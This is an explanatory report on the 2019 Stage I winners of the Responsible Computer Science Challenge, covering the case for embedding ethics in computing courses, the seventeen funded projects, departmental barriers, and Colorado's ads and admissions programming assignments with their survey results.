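# The 2019 Stage I Winners of the Responsible Computer Science Challenge

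## The competition and the case for teaching ethics inside technical courses

The Responsible Computer Science Challenge was a grant competition that paid US colleges and universities to build ethics into their undergraduate computer science courses. Its funders were Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser; Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of Pam Omidyar and eBay founder Pierre Omidyar; Schmidt Futures, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded; and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the craigslist founder's charitable organization. They opened the competition on 10 October 2018 with up to $3.5 million to award and named the first 17 winners on 30 April 2019.

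The winners proposed versions of embedded ethics, which is ethics taught within a technical course through its lectures, assignments or discussions. The usual alternative is a standalone course on the ethics or social effects of computing. Much of the disagreement over the Challenge's premise is about how much either format can achieve without the other.

### How the competition worked

Kathy Pham, a computer scientist and Mozilla Fellow, led the Challenge with Yoav Schlesinger of Omidyar Network. Mozilla's *Announcing a Competition for Ethics in Computer Science* describes its two stages. For Stage I, professors had until 13 December 2018 to submit an idea for changing an existing undergraduate course, either alone or in a team with graduate students and teaching assistants. They could change the syllabus, for instance by adding a reading or exercise on ethics to every class meeting, or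 the teaching, for instance by bringing in teaching assistants from an ethics department. Winners would get up to $150,000 each to develop and pilot their ideas. Stage II would award up to $200,000 each to spread the most promising approaches.

Schlesinger told Nazerian (2018) that the funders did not want new courses built from scratch but were otherwise leaving the form open. Nazerian's article, *New Competition Wants to Bring Ethics to Undergraduate Computer Science Classrooms*, appeared in EdSurge, an education news site in which Omidyar Network is an investor.

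Omidyar Network and Mozilla wrote the selection criteria together. These included feasibility, impact and scalability (The Harvard Crimson, 2019). A panel of 19 independent judges from universities, community organizations and the technology industry then deliberated for three weeks. The judges the funders named at the launch included Harvey Mudd College president Maria Klawe, Stanford ethics professor Joshua Cohen, and Bobby Schnabel, a Colorado computer scientist and former chief executive of ACM, the main professional society for computing.

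Mozilla's *$2.4 Million in Prizes for Schools Teaching Ethics Alongside Computer Science* announced the 17 winning projects, which were in 13 states. The winners' computer science programs ranged from 87 students to 3,650, at public and private universities, liberal arts colleges and a community college. Pham said that the winners would release their materials and methods openly so that others could adapt them. Open release mattered a great deal, since grants of this size could reach only a few courses on each campus unless other departments copied the results. The variety of institutions helps, because a method that depends on philosophy doctoral students may be no use to a small college. The 17 are not a representative sample, however, because these teams wanted to teach ethics and had volunteered to do it.

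Mozilla put the Stage I total at $2.4 million, and Omidyar Network put it at $2.47 million for the same 17 projects, so Mozilla probably rounded down. The larger figure averages about $145,000 a project. Harvard and Bemidji State University in Minnesota each received the full $150,000, but Bowdoin College's *Bowdoin Selected for Pioneering Computer Science Ethics Challenge* (2019) gives the college's award as $113,000. If every other project had received the maximum, the total would have passed $2.5 million, so at least one more must have received less.

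The count of winners also varies, between 17 and 19. There were 17 awards, but one went to a University of Utah project with partners at Haverford College and Brown University. When the grantees met in July 2020, the Mozilla Foundation counted those three institutions separately and referred to 19 awardees.

### Why embed ethics at all

In the mid-2000s ABET, which accredits US computing degrees, began to require that students understand ethical and social issues, but it gave no clear guidance on how to teach them. *Integrating Ethics into Introductory Programming Classes* (Fiesler, Friske and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most common approach in a sample of accredited programs was a required standalone course in the third or fourth year. Instructors of first programming courses who were surveyed in 2006 rated ethics among the least important topics, and a 2019 review of syllabi for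 such courses found no mention of ethics among the learning outcomes.

The best figures on US requirements come from Richard Blumenthal of Regis University, who reviewed the catalogs of 500 bachelor's programs in computer science. *Multiple Approaches for Teaching Responsible Computing* (Doore, Trim and colleagues, 2025), which Blumenthal co-wrote, reports that 45% of the programs required one course on society, ethics and professional conduct within the computer science department. Another 7% required a technology-focused ethics course in the philosophy department, for a total of 52%. Nearly half of the programs therefore let students graduate without a dedicated course on the ethics of technology. Those students may still have studied ethics within technical courses, but the survey cannot measure how common this was, because catalogs list required courses and not individual exercises, such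 as an ethics exercise in a databases class.

Fiesler and colleagues, who ran the Challenge project at the University of Colorado Boulder, give three reasons not to rely only on standalone ethics courses. Many people who learn to program never major in computing, so a course for majors does not reach them. Students also form their professional values throughout their studies, and a class near the end of the degree may come after two or three years in which nobody has raised ethics. Finally, a separate course gives the impression that ethics is separate from technical work and is other people's responsibility.

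These complaints do not all have the same remedy. A department could deal with lateness by moving its standalone course to the first year. Embedding reaches non-majors only if it happens in courses they take, which is one reason the Colorado team chose introductory programming. A module in an advanced machine learning class would miss them just as a standalone course does. Only the complaint about separation is an objection to the standalone format itself, and it rests on a claim about what students infer from how a curriculum is arranged. Doore and colleagues cite several studies in which students failed to see the point of a dedicated course when it was their only ethics teaching. This evidence supports the claim but doesn't establish whether a couple of embedded assignments would change the students' minds.

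Paula Goldman, who headed Omidyar Network's technology and society lab at the launch, argued that making ethical reflection optional teaches students that it is an afterthought. This argument works well against an elective but has less force against a compulsory course, which about half of the programs in Blumenthal's survey had.

### What a separate course does better

A standalone ethics course has a whole semester to cover material that an instructor with a syllabus full of algorithms cannot fit into one class meeting. Doore and colleagues illustrate the difference with data preparation. First-year students might clean a file of demographic records in Python and have a short lesson on checking where the data came from. In a later dedicated course, the same students could spend weeks on how organizations collect data, whether the people in the data consented, how the choice of categories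 affects the conclusions, and what checks a dataset needs before anyone trains a model on it.

Instructors also complain that they lack the time and expertise to embed ethics in their courses. Colleen Greer and Marty Wolf, who led the Bemidji project, interviewed department chairs and faculty for work they published in 2020. The interviews suggested that instructors left ethics out because they lacked the background, felt short of time or had no suitable materials. Their departments cited accreditation standards as a reason not to spend more on training them. At a meeting in London in October 2019, soon after many of the Challenge's grantees had begun teaching the new material, the Mozilla Foundation recorded lack of time and difficulty persuading colleagues among the grantees' common problems. The grantees had funding and a strong interest in the subject, so an ordinary department would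 presumably find embedding ethics harder.

Some resistance to teaching ethics inside technical courses is about principle rather than logistics. In 1996 a computer science professor wrote to the society's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, in response to a report funded by the National Science Foundation, which had recommended adding ethics to core courses while keeping standalone ones. The professor objected that ethical consideration was "not doing computer science" and that it was hard to imagine a computer scientist teaching it. Both the recommendation and the objection were more than twenty years old by the time the Challenge set out to fund this kind of teaching.

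The shortage of expertise affects standalone courses too. Doore and colleagues cite critics who worry about the quality of ethics courses taught by computing faculty with no training in the humanities or social sciences. But a department needs only one or two competent people to run a standalone course, whereas embedding ethics across the curriculum requires some competence or outside help in every course involved.

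The amount of help needed depends on the kind of embedding, and Doore and colleagues rank the options roughly by the preparation they take. The lightest is a single assignment with a social setting, in which students build the same data structure as before but for a problem that affects people. Because the technical content stays the same, the assignment takes almost no class time, but this also leaves little room for discussion. The next option is a module, a self-contained unit of teaching that often fills one or two class sessions. A visiting philosopher can lead a module that is slightly separate from the rest of the course, but the course's own instructor has to help write one that builds on a topic the class has already covered. Doore and colleagues prefer this more integrated kind, citing what they describe as growing evidence that it may benefit students. The most demanding option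 short of a full course is a theme, such as access to fast internet, that runs through a semester's lectures and assignments.

Doore and colleagues decline to rank the dedicated course above or below the embedded forms and advise departments to offer both. Their advice is notable because they had as much reason as anyone to argue that embedding could replace the standalone course. Stacy Doore led Bowdoin's project, Atri Rudra led the University at Buffalo's, Schnabel was a judge, and another author works for the Mozilla Foundation. Fiesler and colleagues also call standalone classes important. The current dispute is over whether a standalone course is enough by itself and who will find the hours to add anything to it.

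### From the classroom to the industry

Pham said at the launch that the funders wanted to produce a new wave of engineers in the short term and "a culture change in Silicon Valley and beyond" in the long term. They reasoned that a few programmers write code that reaches billions of people and affects what news they read or whether they get a loan, and that these programmers would build different products if they learned as students to ask what software should do. Thomas Kalil of Schmidt Futures described the goal more modestly, as giving computer scientists the tools to get the most out of powerful technologies while managing the risks. Thirty-five industry leaders, including senior people at Microsoft, Instagram and Lyft, signed an open letter in support.

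A reader could accept the rest of the case for embedding and still doubt this last step. New graduates do not set product strategy, and employers pay them to ship products. A February 2022 *Fortune* article, quoted on the website of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2022), argued that the industry lacked the incentives to build ethics into design, and that releasing a product first and apologizing later remained the easier way to do business. Students may sense this. Doore and colleagues warn instructors that some students disengage because they cannot see how they could influence such large companies.

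Wolf gave a partial answer, quoted in a local television report on the Bemidji award (Scott, 2019). Wolf said that computing workplaces often do not support open discussion of social and ethical concerns, so they need professionals who have practiced having such conversations. This is plausible but hard to test, because it would require following graduates into their jobs. The published rules for the two stages called for curricula, pilots and wider adoption, but did not include tracking what students did afterwards.

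### Stage II and the later rounds

Stage II went ahead, but no full list of its recipients appears to be public. The Georgetown Ethics Lab's *Ethics Lab & Dept. of Computer Science receive Mozilla grant* confirms that Georgetown won renewed support to test and refine its materials with faculty at other universities. The Mozilla Foundation, looking back on the first cohort, mentions that Santa Clara University took part in both stages. The awardee page of the foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge* site sorts grantees by country and year but does not list Stage II separately. Mozilla says that the Challenge awarded $3.5 million between 2018 and 2021. Subtracting Omidyar Network's figure for Stage I leaves a little over $1 million, which would fund about five awards at the $200,000 maximum or a larger number of smaller ones.

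The grantees also wrote a handbook, the Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook, after working on the idea at the London meeting. Pham and Rudra edited it, and it came out in 2021. According to the Mozilla Foundation, it has twenty sections by more than thirty authors from 22 colleges and universities. The three institutions beyond the 19 grantees are probably Colby, Guilford and Loyola University of Chicago, which are all listed as contributors. According to the University at Buffalo's *UB teams with Mozilla to further integrate ethics into computing curricula* (2021), each section offers questions for instructors, step-by-step checklists and case studies from the participating institutions. Several sections address obstacles the grantees had met, with advice on working across disciplines, satisfying accreditors and getting credit for the work at tenure review. The case studies are the grantees'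 accounts of their own programs, so they are more useful as a guide to doing the work than as evidence that it succeeds.

Mozilla later shortened the name to the Responsible Computing Challenge and took it abroad with money from USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency. Eight Kenyan universities each received $25,000 in June 2023 (Mozilla Foundation, *Announcing Kenya's Inaugural Cohort of Responsible Computing Challenge Awardees*, 2023), and nine Indian universities each received the same amount a year later (Mozilla Foundation, *The Responsible Computing Challenge Announces First Awardees in India*, 2024).

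In the United States, the Mozilla Foundation (2023) announced 15 new awards totaling $2,225,000 on 30 October 2023. The Mellon Foundation, a major funder of the humanities, had joined the original backers, and the projects drew far more on the humanities, library science and social sciences than before. For example, a team at Howard University set out to develop tools for detecting and correcting bias in the way AI programmers read data. Northeastern, Buffalo and Berkeley, which had all won in 2019, also received new awards.

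For 2026, Mozilla and Mellon planned about ten more US grants of up to $125,000 each over two years. The Mozilla Foundation's *Responsible Computing Challenge funding opportunity* makes two features of the 2019 competition explicit conditions. Applicants must agree to open licensing, and a proposal for a standalone "ethics in computing" course is ineligible unless it also integrates the subject into the curriculum. The program's main page](https://) still describes the round as forthcoming, and Mozilla does not appear to have named the recipients.

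## The seventeen projects: who led them, what they proposed and what they reported

The 17 teams that won in April 2019 all planned to teach ethics within computer science courses, but they differed in who would teach it and how. Seven wrote assignments, modules or other course materials. Three brought in ethics specialists, and four used discussion, role play or stories. Two planned student projects with outside organizations, and Bemidji State planned to train faculty at other universities. These groups overlap because almost every team wrote some teaching material.

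The plans in the table are from Mozilla's 2019 announcement. The results are from a review the Mozilla Foundation published in November 2022, after the grantees met to present their work. The grantees were describing their own projects to one of their funders, so the last column records what they say they made and taught.

| Method | Institution | Principal investigators | Plan in 2019 | Reported result by 2022 |
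|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course materials | University of Colorado Boulder | Casey Fiesler | Ethics in introductory programming; ethics fellows in advanced courses | Programming assignments on ads, admissions, content moderation and passwords |
| Course materials | University of Utah, with Haverford College and Brown University | Suresh Venkatasubramanian, Sorelle Friedler, Seny Kamara | Algorithms problems that raise social issues | Open slides and assignments; new introductory sequence at Haverford; 15 courses at Brown |
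| Course materials | Columbia University | Augustin Chaintreau | An "ethical companion" to course textbooks | Revised network analysis course, due to become a core class |
| Course materials | University at Buffalo | Atri Rudra | Ethics in every year, from first-year seminar to final project | Materials in five courses; new course on machine learning and society |
| Course materials | Allegheny College | Oliver Bonham-Carter | Readings, exercises and expert talks in AI and data courses | 30+ courses, over 700 students; podcast and video series |
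| Course materials | Santa Clara University | Sukanya Manna, Shiva Houshmand, Subramaniam Vincent | Modules on software, security and data ethics; free online versions | About 600 students; web page of teaching resources |
| Course materials | University of California, Berkeley | James Demmel, Cathryn Carson | A "Human Contexts and Ethics Toolkit" | About 7,000 students a year in three very large classes |
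| Ethics specialists | Harvard University | Barbara Grosz | More open materials from an existing program | 100+ modules in 40+ courses |
| Ethics specialists | Georgetown University | Nitin Vaidya | Exercises with the university's Ethics Lab across a semester | Exercises in three courses; nearly 400 students |
| Ethics specialists | Northeastern University | Christo Wilson | Lectures, cases and exercises, with a philosophy adviser | Modules; two permanent hires |
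| Discussion and stories | Georgia Institute of Technology | Ellen Zegura | Role-playing games about new technology | Role plays on self-driving buses and AI in college admissions |
| Discussion and stories | Bowdoin College | Stacy Doore | "Ethical narratives laboratories" using fiction, film and interviews | Online collection with Colby College; 14 modules, 464 students |
| Discussion and stories | Washington University in St. Louis | Ron Cytron | Group discussions in "studio sessions" | Semester-long groups of five; new data science course |
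| Discussion and stories | University of Maryland, Baltimore County | Helena Mentis | Peer discussion, "red teams" and training for teaching assistants | Introductory course materials; research on peer discussion |
| Outside organizations | Miami Dade College | Antonio Delgado | Projects with local nonprofits and government agencies | Certificate with an AI ethics course, in development |
| Outside organizations | University of California, Davis | Nina Amenta, Gerardo Con Díaz, Xin Liu | Humanities and social science, then a "conscientious" senior project | No entry in the review |
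| Faculty training | Bemidji State University | Marty J. Wolf, Colleen Greer | Workshops for faculty at other institutions | Workshop materials; 40+ expert evaluations of modules |

Some of the leads have changed. The Mozilla Foundation now lists Allison Cooper, who teaches cinema studies, as the lead for Bowdoin, and Doore has moved to Colby. Miami Dade names George Gabb as its principal investigator.

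Some plans changed too. Columbia proposed a companion to textbooks, but its 2022 entry describes a single course and the research papers it produced. Santa Clara promised free online courses but reported a page of resources. Neither change is necessarily a failure, since the pandemic began during the first year of teaching, but the list of proposals is a poor guide to what other departments can now use.

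### Social questions inside algorithms problems

A data structures course teaches students to store data so that programs can use it efficiently. The Utah, Haverford and Brown team kept the usual technical lessons and changed the problems students practice on. The team's website, *Responsible Problem Solving*, has the slides and assignments.

An early assignment is about risk assessments, scores that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Students read *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into racial bias in these scores, and watch a short video about it. A second video, by a Haverford student, explains the criminal justice background. Students then write a Java program that reads in data and organizes it into classes, templates that group related data with the operations on it.

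In a later assignment, students look for duplicate entries in voter rolls. The simplest method compares every pair of records, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* records, or about 500 billion for a million voters. Sorting the records puts matching entries side by side and takes roughly *n* log *n* steps, or about 20 million. A hash table calculates each record's storage location from its contents, so identical records land in the same place and finding them takes only about one lookup per record. Students normally compare these methods by running time, but here they also consider energy use. A related algorithms lesson introduces a Python package that estimates a program's electricity use and carbon emissions.

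Two voters can share a name and a date of birth, so a program that identifies duplicates by those fields alone may strike an eligible voter from the roll. A stricter matching rule protects that voter but leaves some real duplicates in place, and analyzing running time can't determine which error is worse.

Instructors can also use much smaller pieces. For a project in which students build a search engine, the team wrote questions about the people the search engine affects, including those whose languages use characters outside the basic English set. Students may get the program working and ignore the setting, especially if the written questions don't count toward the grade.

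Brown paid undergraduates to do much of the extra work. *A New Model for Weaving Responsible Computing Into Courses* (Cohen, Precel and colleagues, 2021) describes how a course could have two special teaching assistants, who each spent six to eight hours a week drafting and often grading new material. Thirteen courses took part in 2019–20. Each was expected to raise social questions several times a semester, at least once in graded work. The department could staff this easily because, unusually, undergraduates already ran most of its courses. The team evaluated the first year through interviews, focus groups and a faculty survey. Only 12 students who were not special assistants joined the focus groups, and most of them already wanted the program to succeed. The evaluation could identify problems in how the program ran, but it could not measure what students had learned.

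The University at Buffalo spread one topic, making broadband internet more widely available, across its algorithms course. According to its *Brief review of responsible computing pedagogical approaches*, students work on the topic in the first week. About six weeks later it leads into a homework question on greedy algorithms, which build a solution by taking the best-looking option at each step.

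### Philosophers alongside course instructors

Harvard's program, Embedded EthiCS, is older than the Challenge. Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2019), in *Embedded EthiCS*, trace it to two elective courses on technology and ethics, where they noticed that even committed students forgot about ethics once absorbed in a design task. They concluded that students needed repeated practice in ordinary technical courses. One philosophy doctoral student wrote modules for four courses in spring 2017, and the pilot covered 14 courses over three semesters.

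Work on a module starts before the semester, when the course instructor and a philosopher (an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow) choose an ethical problem that the course material raises, so that the philosopher has time to learn the technical background. The philosopher then prepares and leads one or two class meetings, with short exercises in which students argue through a case, and writes an assignment. The instructor helps design the module and attends the class. Grosz and colleagues also want instructors to count the assignment toward the grade and to mention the topic at other points in the course, so that students don't think it is optional. They estimate that the instructor contributes about three hours. Preparing and teaching three or four modules in a term takes the philosopher 14 to 20 hours a week.

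In the introductory machine learning course, the philosopher began with theories of what makes discrimination wrong. Students then considered an employer whose hiring methods had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. Under an anti-classification theory, the question is whether the employer treated people differently because of race. Under an anti-subordination theory, it is whether the practice helps keep a disadvantaged group in its position, so the two theories can lead to opposite conclusions about the same employer. The class applied this distinction to COMPAS, the risk assessment tool that ProPublica had investigated, and to the conflict between mathematical definitions of fairness. For the assignment, students had to design a hiring algorithm that would reduce racial disparities while producing good labor market outcomes, and defend their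 choices. Haverford's students learn about COMPAS while writing code and spend much less time on moral theory.

Harvard surveyed students after each session in the pilot. In every course, more than 80% agreed that the session was interesting, and in all but two, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. This is good evidence that students welcomed the modules, but it doesn't show whether they reasoned any better, and Grosz and colleagues did not claim it did. They thought tests before and after a single course would reveal little because each module is so small, and they hoped to find ways to measure the effect over several years.

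Cohen and colleagues, at Brown, disagree with Harvard about who should do this teaching. They argue that the word "ethics" makes computer science faculty feel unqualified and leads some students to think the subject is outside computing. They also describe Harvard's modules as isolated from the rest of the course. Grosz and colleagues, at Harvard, argue that philosophers should be involved in the teaching because evaluating arguments about what people should do is the work of philosophy. Brown did look for someone with expertise in ethics or social science, but could not find anyone available in the first year.

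*Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the Harvard and Northeastern teams, reports that Harvard's program is still running, typically with modules in 24 courses a year. The program has recently employed up to four full-time philosophy postdocs and a permanent director. A small college could not afford that staff, but by 2022 Harvard had begun testing a version in which computer science instructors lead well-developed modules with a postdoc's help.

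At Northeastern, a pilot with postdocs led the computer science and philosophy departments to jointly hire two permanent teaching faculty. They design and deliver modules in place of one standard course. Universities don't usually create permanent posts for something they expect to drop, so these hires are stronger evidence of lasting support than the number of modules.

Georgetown's specialists came from its Ethics Lab, which employs philosophers and designers. They returned to the same course several times in a semester. Before one session in an introductory AI course, each student picked an AI tool and analyzed its aims, advantages and drawbacks. The lab's *Students Engage in Ethical Perspectives of AI* lists healthcare, criminal justice and facial recognition tools among the students' choices.

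### Role play, discussion and outside partners

In Georgia Tech's role plays, students speak for people whose interests may differ from their own. The university's *Ellen Zegura Receives Mozilla Grant to Teach Social Responsibility in Computing* (2019) announced two role plays, one about a company's internal discussion of a technology such as facial recognition and the other about a community meeting on a technology such as self-driving cars. The community meeting later became a scenario about buses.

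*Role Play Scenario* (Borenstein, Meng and colleagues, 2019) describes a company that wants to test a fleet of driverless public buses in a city's downtown for a year. The company promises fewer accidents and says the city will soon save money because it won't have to pay drivers. City officials like the idea and may get a federal grant to help buy the buses. To qualify, they must first consult the public through a committee of stakeholders, which includes company representatives with computer science expertise.

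The instructor hands out the scenario and assigns roles, and students use background readings to work out what their characters would want. They then hold the committee meeting, question one another's claims and decide whether to recommend the trial. The exercise works because much of the information comes from a company with something to sell, so students have to ask what the company has left out. A student playing a company engineer also has to explain the technology to people who could lose their jobs to it.

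A panel led by Bemidji's Colleen Greer and Jaye Nias assessed the exercise in December 2021. The panel expected it to appeal most to students in cities and suggested extra readings on disability and neighborhoods. It also expected upper-level students to handle the scenarios best, although the project had planned to start with introductory courses. Bemidji State University's *Self-driving Buses* (2022) warns that the exercise can take up to two hours and that instructors must actively steer the discussion. The Mozilla Foundation's *Role Play* says that instructors can fit the activity into one class period, especially if students get their roles beforehand.

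Miami Dade built a shorter role play about facial recognition. Students get ten minutes to study their roles and then about twenty for a city meeting, where a volunteer plays the mayor and moderates. The college also worked with outside organizations, as it had proposed. Miami Dade College's *Mozilla Responsible Computer Science Challenge* names Miami EdTech and Code for South Florida as sources of student projects, but it does not give the number of students who took part or describe what they built.

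Washington University held discussions without assigning students characters. Instructors in its introductory course also taught a module on fairness before the pandemic. Students studied ways to divide a cake fairly and then examined a biased auction, so they could compare a fair procedure with an unfair one.

Little is known about the results at UC Davis, and there appears to be no public account of whether any student completed a "conscientious" senior project. The team attended the grantees' meetings in October 2019 and July 2020, and Amenta, Liu and their colleague Michael Neff contributed to the grantees' handbook, the *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook*. The missing entry in the 2022 review therefore doesn't mean that the team dropped out early.

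### Why departments resist

Bemidji's team wanted to reach public universities where faculty have heavy teaching loads, because it saw little sign that the work at research universities and private colleges had spread there. Greer and Wolf interviewed five computer science department chairs at state universities for *Overcoming Barriers to Including Ethics and Social Responsibility in Computing Courses*. They also sent surveys to 150 faculty members and received 16 replies.

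The chairs mostly described their job as producing graduates who could build reliable products and find work. One said instructors of later courses complained about unprepared students, which pressured earlier courses to spend their limited time on programming. Another, in a department of forty, said only two people taught its ethics course. Greer and Wolf, like the Colorado team, worry about the message this sends to students.

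Chairs also thought that faculty would add ethics if the department told them to. Without a departmental decision, an instructor who took time from a required topic for ethics could expect criticism, and one chair said such a decision would give faculty the "cover" they needed. If this is right, a grant to one enthusiastic professor may change only that professor's courses. Partnerships like Harvard's face a further obstacle at these universities. One chair was unsure whether they had the authority to put a psychologist in charge of a senior computer science course, and cited the faculty union as a barrier to teaching across departments.

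In the survey, 12 of the 16 respondents called responsible computing important to their teaching, and the other four called it somewhat important. But of the 12 who answered a question about individual courses, nine chose "does not apply" for both AI and databases. Greer and Wolf see a discrepancy, but some of the nine may not have taught those courses. With so few replies, the study can identify obstacles but not measure how common they are.

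A later survey suggests that competition for space in the curriculum is widespread. According to Georgia Tech, Barkhuff surveyed associate chairs and deans at 81 US computing programs about master's degrees. Of the respondents, 72% thought ethics should be a requirement, but only 46% said their institution required an ethics course. One reason for hesitating to require ethics was that it would displace a technical course.

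Bemidji responded with workshops of five to six hours for computer science faculty and colleagues from the humanities or social sciences. Participants discuss what responsible computing means to them, then see how to use that kind of conversation to design a module. The workshops address the lack of expertise, but they cannot produce the departmental decision that the chairs described.

### What the totals count

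At the start of its 2022 review, the Mozilla Foundation credited the grantees with more than 100 distinct classes for more than 15,000 students, but its entry for Berkeley alone lists 20,000 students. The entries for Allegheny, Santa Clara, Georgetown, and Bowdoin and Colby bring the total to about 22,000, and those for Harvard, Brown, Buffalo and others give no student numbers. "More than 15,000" is true of that total but oddly low, so Mozilla may have written its summary from older figures.

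In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation put the number at over 50,000 students in 100 courses. Another year at Berkeley would have added about 7,000 to the 22,000. The remaining 20,000 or more would have to come from projects without published figures or result from a different way of counting. Neither page explains its method. Until Mozilla publishes a breakdown, the 50,000 figure is too uncertain to measure the program's reach.

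It is also unclear whether each student was counted only once. Berkeley's total covers three very large classes, and a student who took two of them might have been counted twice.

The figure of 100 courses is easier to reconstruct. Harvard's 40, Allegheny's 30, Brown's 15, the nine at Bowdoin and Colby, and Buffalo's five add up to 99 before counting the smaller projects. Most of these courses already existed and faculty added material to them, so "created" is the wrong word. Harvard's 40 also appear to include courses from its pilot, which ended before the Challenge began. In the total, a one-day module counts the same as a theme that runs all semester.

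Counts like these suggest that the teams taught the material, and Berkeley's figures show that changing a few huge classes can reach many more students than the same effort in a small seminar. They don't measure whether students understood the material, could spot an ethical problem without prompting, or acted differently at work.

The grantees' *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook* explains that attendance is a weak measure of learning because students need repeated practice to think critically about technology. The number of times each student encounters the material therefore matters as well as the number of students. Brown's department set a target for every major to take four to eight courses with responsible computing content. Other departments could check their progress from enrollment records, but Mozilla's totals do not show how many such courses each student took.

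## Colorado's programming assignments and what students said about them

Casey Fiesler's team at the University of Colorado Boulder made small changes to programming assignments in some very large courses. Ethics specialists who did not teach the courses gave existing assignments a new setting but kept the technical content. In *Ethics In Tech*, Tan gives Fiesler's example of an exercise on building a fortune teller that becomes one on building a personalized ad. Instructors and teaching assistants then adjusted the drafts to suit their courses and wrote the grading criteria. The team chose this method because instructors of big introductory classes have little time to develop new material.

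In 2019–20 the team replaced two assignments in each of three introductory courses. Students wrote the programs in Python or C++, depending on the course, and then discussed the ethical issues, usually with a guest speaker. After the pilot, the instructor of a small summer class built ethics into the whole course through five case studies, each with a discussion, some coding and a written reflection. The figures below are from Fiesler and colleagues.

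| Course | Main audience | Students | Change | Survey responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science in Python, fall 2019 | Non-majors in science and engineering; undeclared students | 170 | 2 of 6 assignments | Not surveyed |
| Computer science in C++, spring 2020 | Computer science and engineering majors | About 700 | 2 of 8 assignments | 135 |
| Information science in Python, fall 2019 and spring 2020 | Information science, communication and journalism students | 195 and 214 | 2 of 8 assignments | 7 (spring only) |
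| Information science in Python, summer 2020 | As above | 17 | Ethics throughout | 11 |

### Personalized ads

The ads assignment teaches conditionals, the if/else statements that let a program choose between actions. Students write three functions for a social media platform. The first shows a dog food ad to any user who owns a dog.

The second function uses only the number of friends a user has. According to the instructions, people with many friends on a platform are more likely to be extroverts, extroverts tend to prefer dogs and introverts cats, and people click more on ads that remind them of their pets. The student's program therefore puts a dog or a cat in the ad, whatever the product is. The third function uses zip code and age to estimate how much money someone has, then advertises either expensive or inexpensive products.

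The conditionals and the guesses about the user both get more complicated with each function. By the end, students have written code that acts on information the user never disclosed. The discussion afterwards covered the retailer Target, whose algorithms could identify pregnant customers, and Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data for political profiling. The function based on friend counts prepares students for the Cambridge Analytica case, in which the company used inferred personality traits to decide how to pitch a message to someone.

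### College admissions

The admissions assignment teaches students to work through lists and to read and write files. Their program reads a file of fictional applicants, calculates a weighted score for each and recommends the best candidates. The score includes "demonstrated interest", which some colleges estimate by tracking whether applicants open emails, visit the college's website or engage with the college on social media.

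Suppose a college rates applicants out of 100 on four measures and gives grades a weight of 0.4, test scores 0.3, course difficulty 0.2 and demonstrated interest 0.1. Applicant A scores 95, 90, 90 and 0, in that order, and Applicant B scores 88, 85, 85 and 80.

- A: 0.4 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 83.0
- B: 0.4 × 88 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 85 + 0.1 × 80 = 85.7

B ranks higher, although A did better on all three academic measures, because B's online activity is worth 8 points and A's academic lead is worth only 5.3. A may want to attend just as much but have no computer at home. An interest score of 28 would have put A ahead.

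Students then look for applicants whom the score misjudges and write code to identify them. Brigham Young University was still using an adapted version of the assignment in September 2025. BYU's *College Admissions Algorithms* (2025) describes a program that flags anyone with an interest score of zero, or whose grades are much better than their test score. Flagged applicants need a score of only 5 out of 10 to be recommended, compared with 6 for everyone else. One fictional applicant with good grades and a poor test score gets 5.79, so she is recommended under the lower threshold.

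The next repair recommends every flagged applicant regardless of score. This would admit someone with terrible grades who had never opened an email from the college, a result the class can debate. Later rules look for a single bad semester or steady improvement. None of them changes the weight on high school quality, even though students from wealthy families are more likely to attend highly rated schools.

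Fiesler's *College Admissions Algorithms* adapts the exercise for students with little computing experience. They choose the weights and the cut-off, test them on three invented applicants and write 100 to 200 words about whom the algorithm might treat badly. In the coding version, the instructor supplies the weights. One Colorado student concluded that the programmer in that version had no ethical responsibility because they were just doing what they were told. The team took this as a sign that it needed to explain responsibility better. It may also reflect a weakness in the assignment, since students earned their grade by following the specification. Letting students choose the weights would make that excuse harder to use.

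Bemidji State University's *College Admissions Algorithms* (2022) reports that its expert panel thought the coding version would take little preparation and suit an instructor new to leading such discussions. The panel also warned that instructors would have to point out the ethical questions and write their own grading rubrics.

### What the survey measured

Only the C++ course produced enough responses for the team to report percentages. Students compared each new assignment with the others in the course.

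| | Less | About the same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much they learned: ads | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| How much they learned: admissions | 10% | 57% | 33% |
| How interesting it was: ads | 20% | 57% | 23% |
| How interesting it was: admissions | 13% | 51% | 36% |

In addition, 51% were somewhat or very interested in having more assignments like these in future programming classes, and 15% were somewhat or very uninterested.

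These answers are most useful to an instructor who worries that ethics will push out programming. About nine in ten respondents thought they had learned at least as much as usual from each assignment. But they were judging their own learning, and the question did not separate programming from ethics. The team had no control group doing the old assignments, so it could not check whether students who did the new ones wrote equally good code afterwards.

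The response rate was about 19%, which the team blamed partly on the pandemic. Fiesler and colleagues say that a majority wanted more of these assignments, but 51% of the 135 respondents is about 69 people, or a tenth of the class. Even a random sample of 135 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The gap between 51% and 15% is too wide to be due to chance, though students who skipped the survey may have felt differently.

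It is also unclear whether students liked the ethical content or the realistic setting. Earlier research had found that real-world settings make programming more engaging, and the team acknowledged that it could not separate the two effects. A comparison with an equally realistic assignment that raised no ethical issue, such as one on bus timetables, would have helped. The admissions assignment did better than the ads assignment, but it taught a different programming topic. Its subject was also familiar, because about half of the respondents who gave their year were freshmen and had recently applied to college.

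The team chose introductory courses partly to reach people who would never take another computing class. However, the survey provides little information about students outside science and engineering, because only seven students replied from the spring information science course, where many such students were enrolled.

When asked to describe an ethics concept from the semester, students mentioned biased algorithms, personalization and privacy about equally often. Some wrote about plagiarism, which the new assignments hadn't covered. Students in the summer class were most engaged by an assignment on self-driving vehicles, and one wrote that "code does not have empathy." That class had 17 students and included ethics in every assignment, so its results can't be used to judge the two replacement assignments.

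### When the code is hard and the ethics is ungraded

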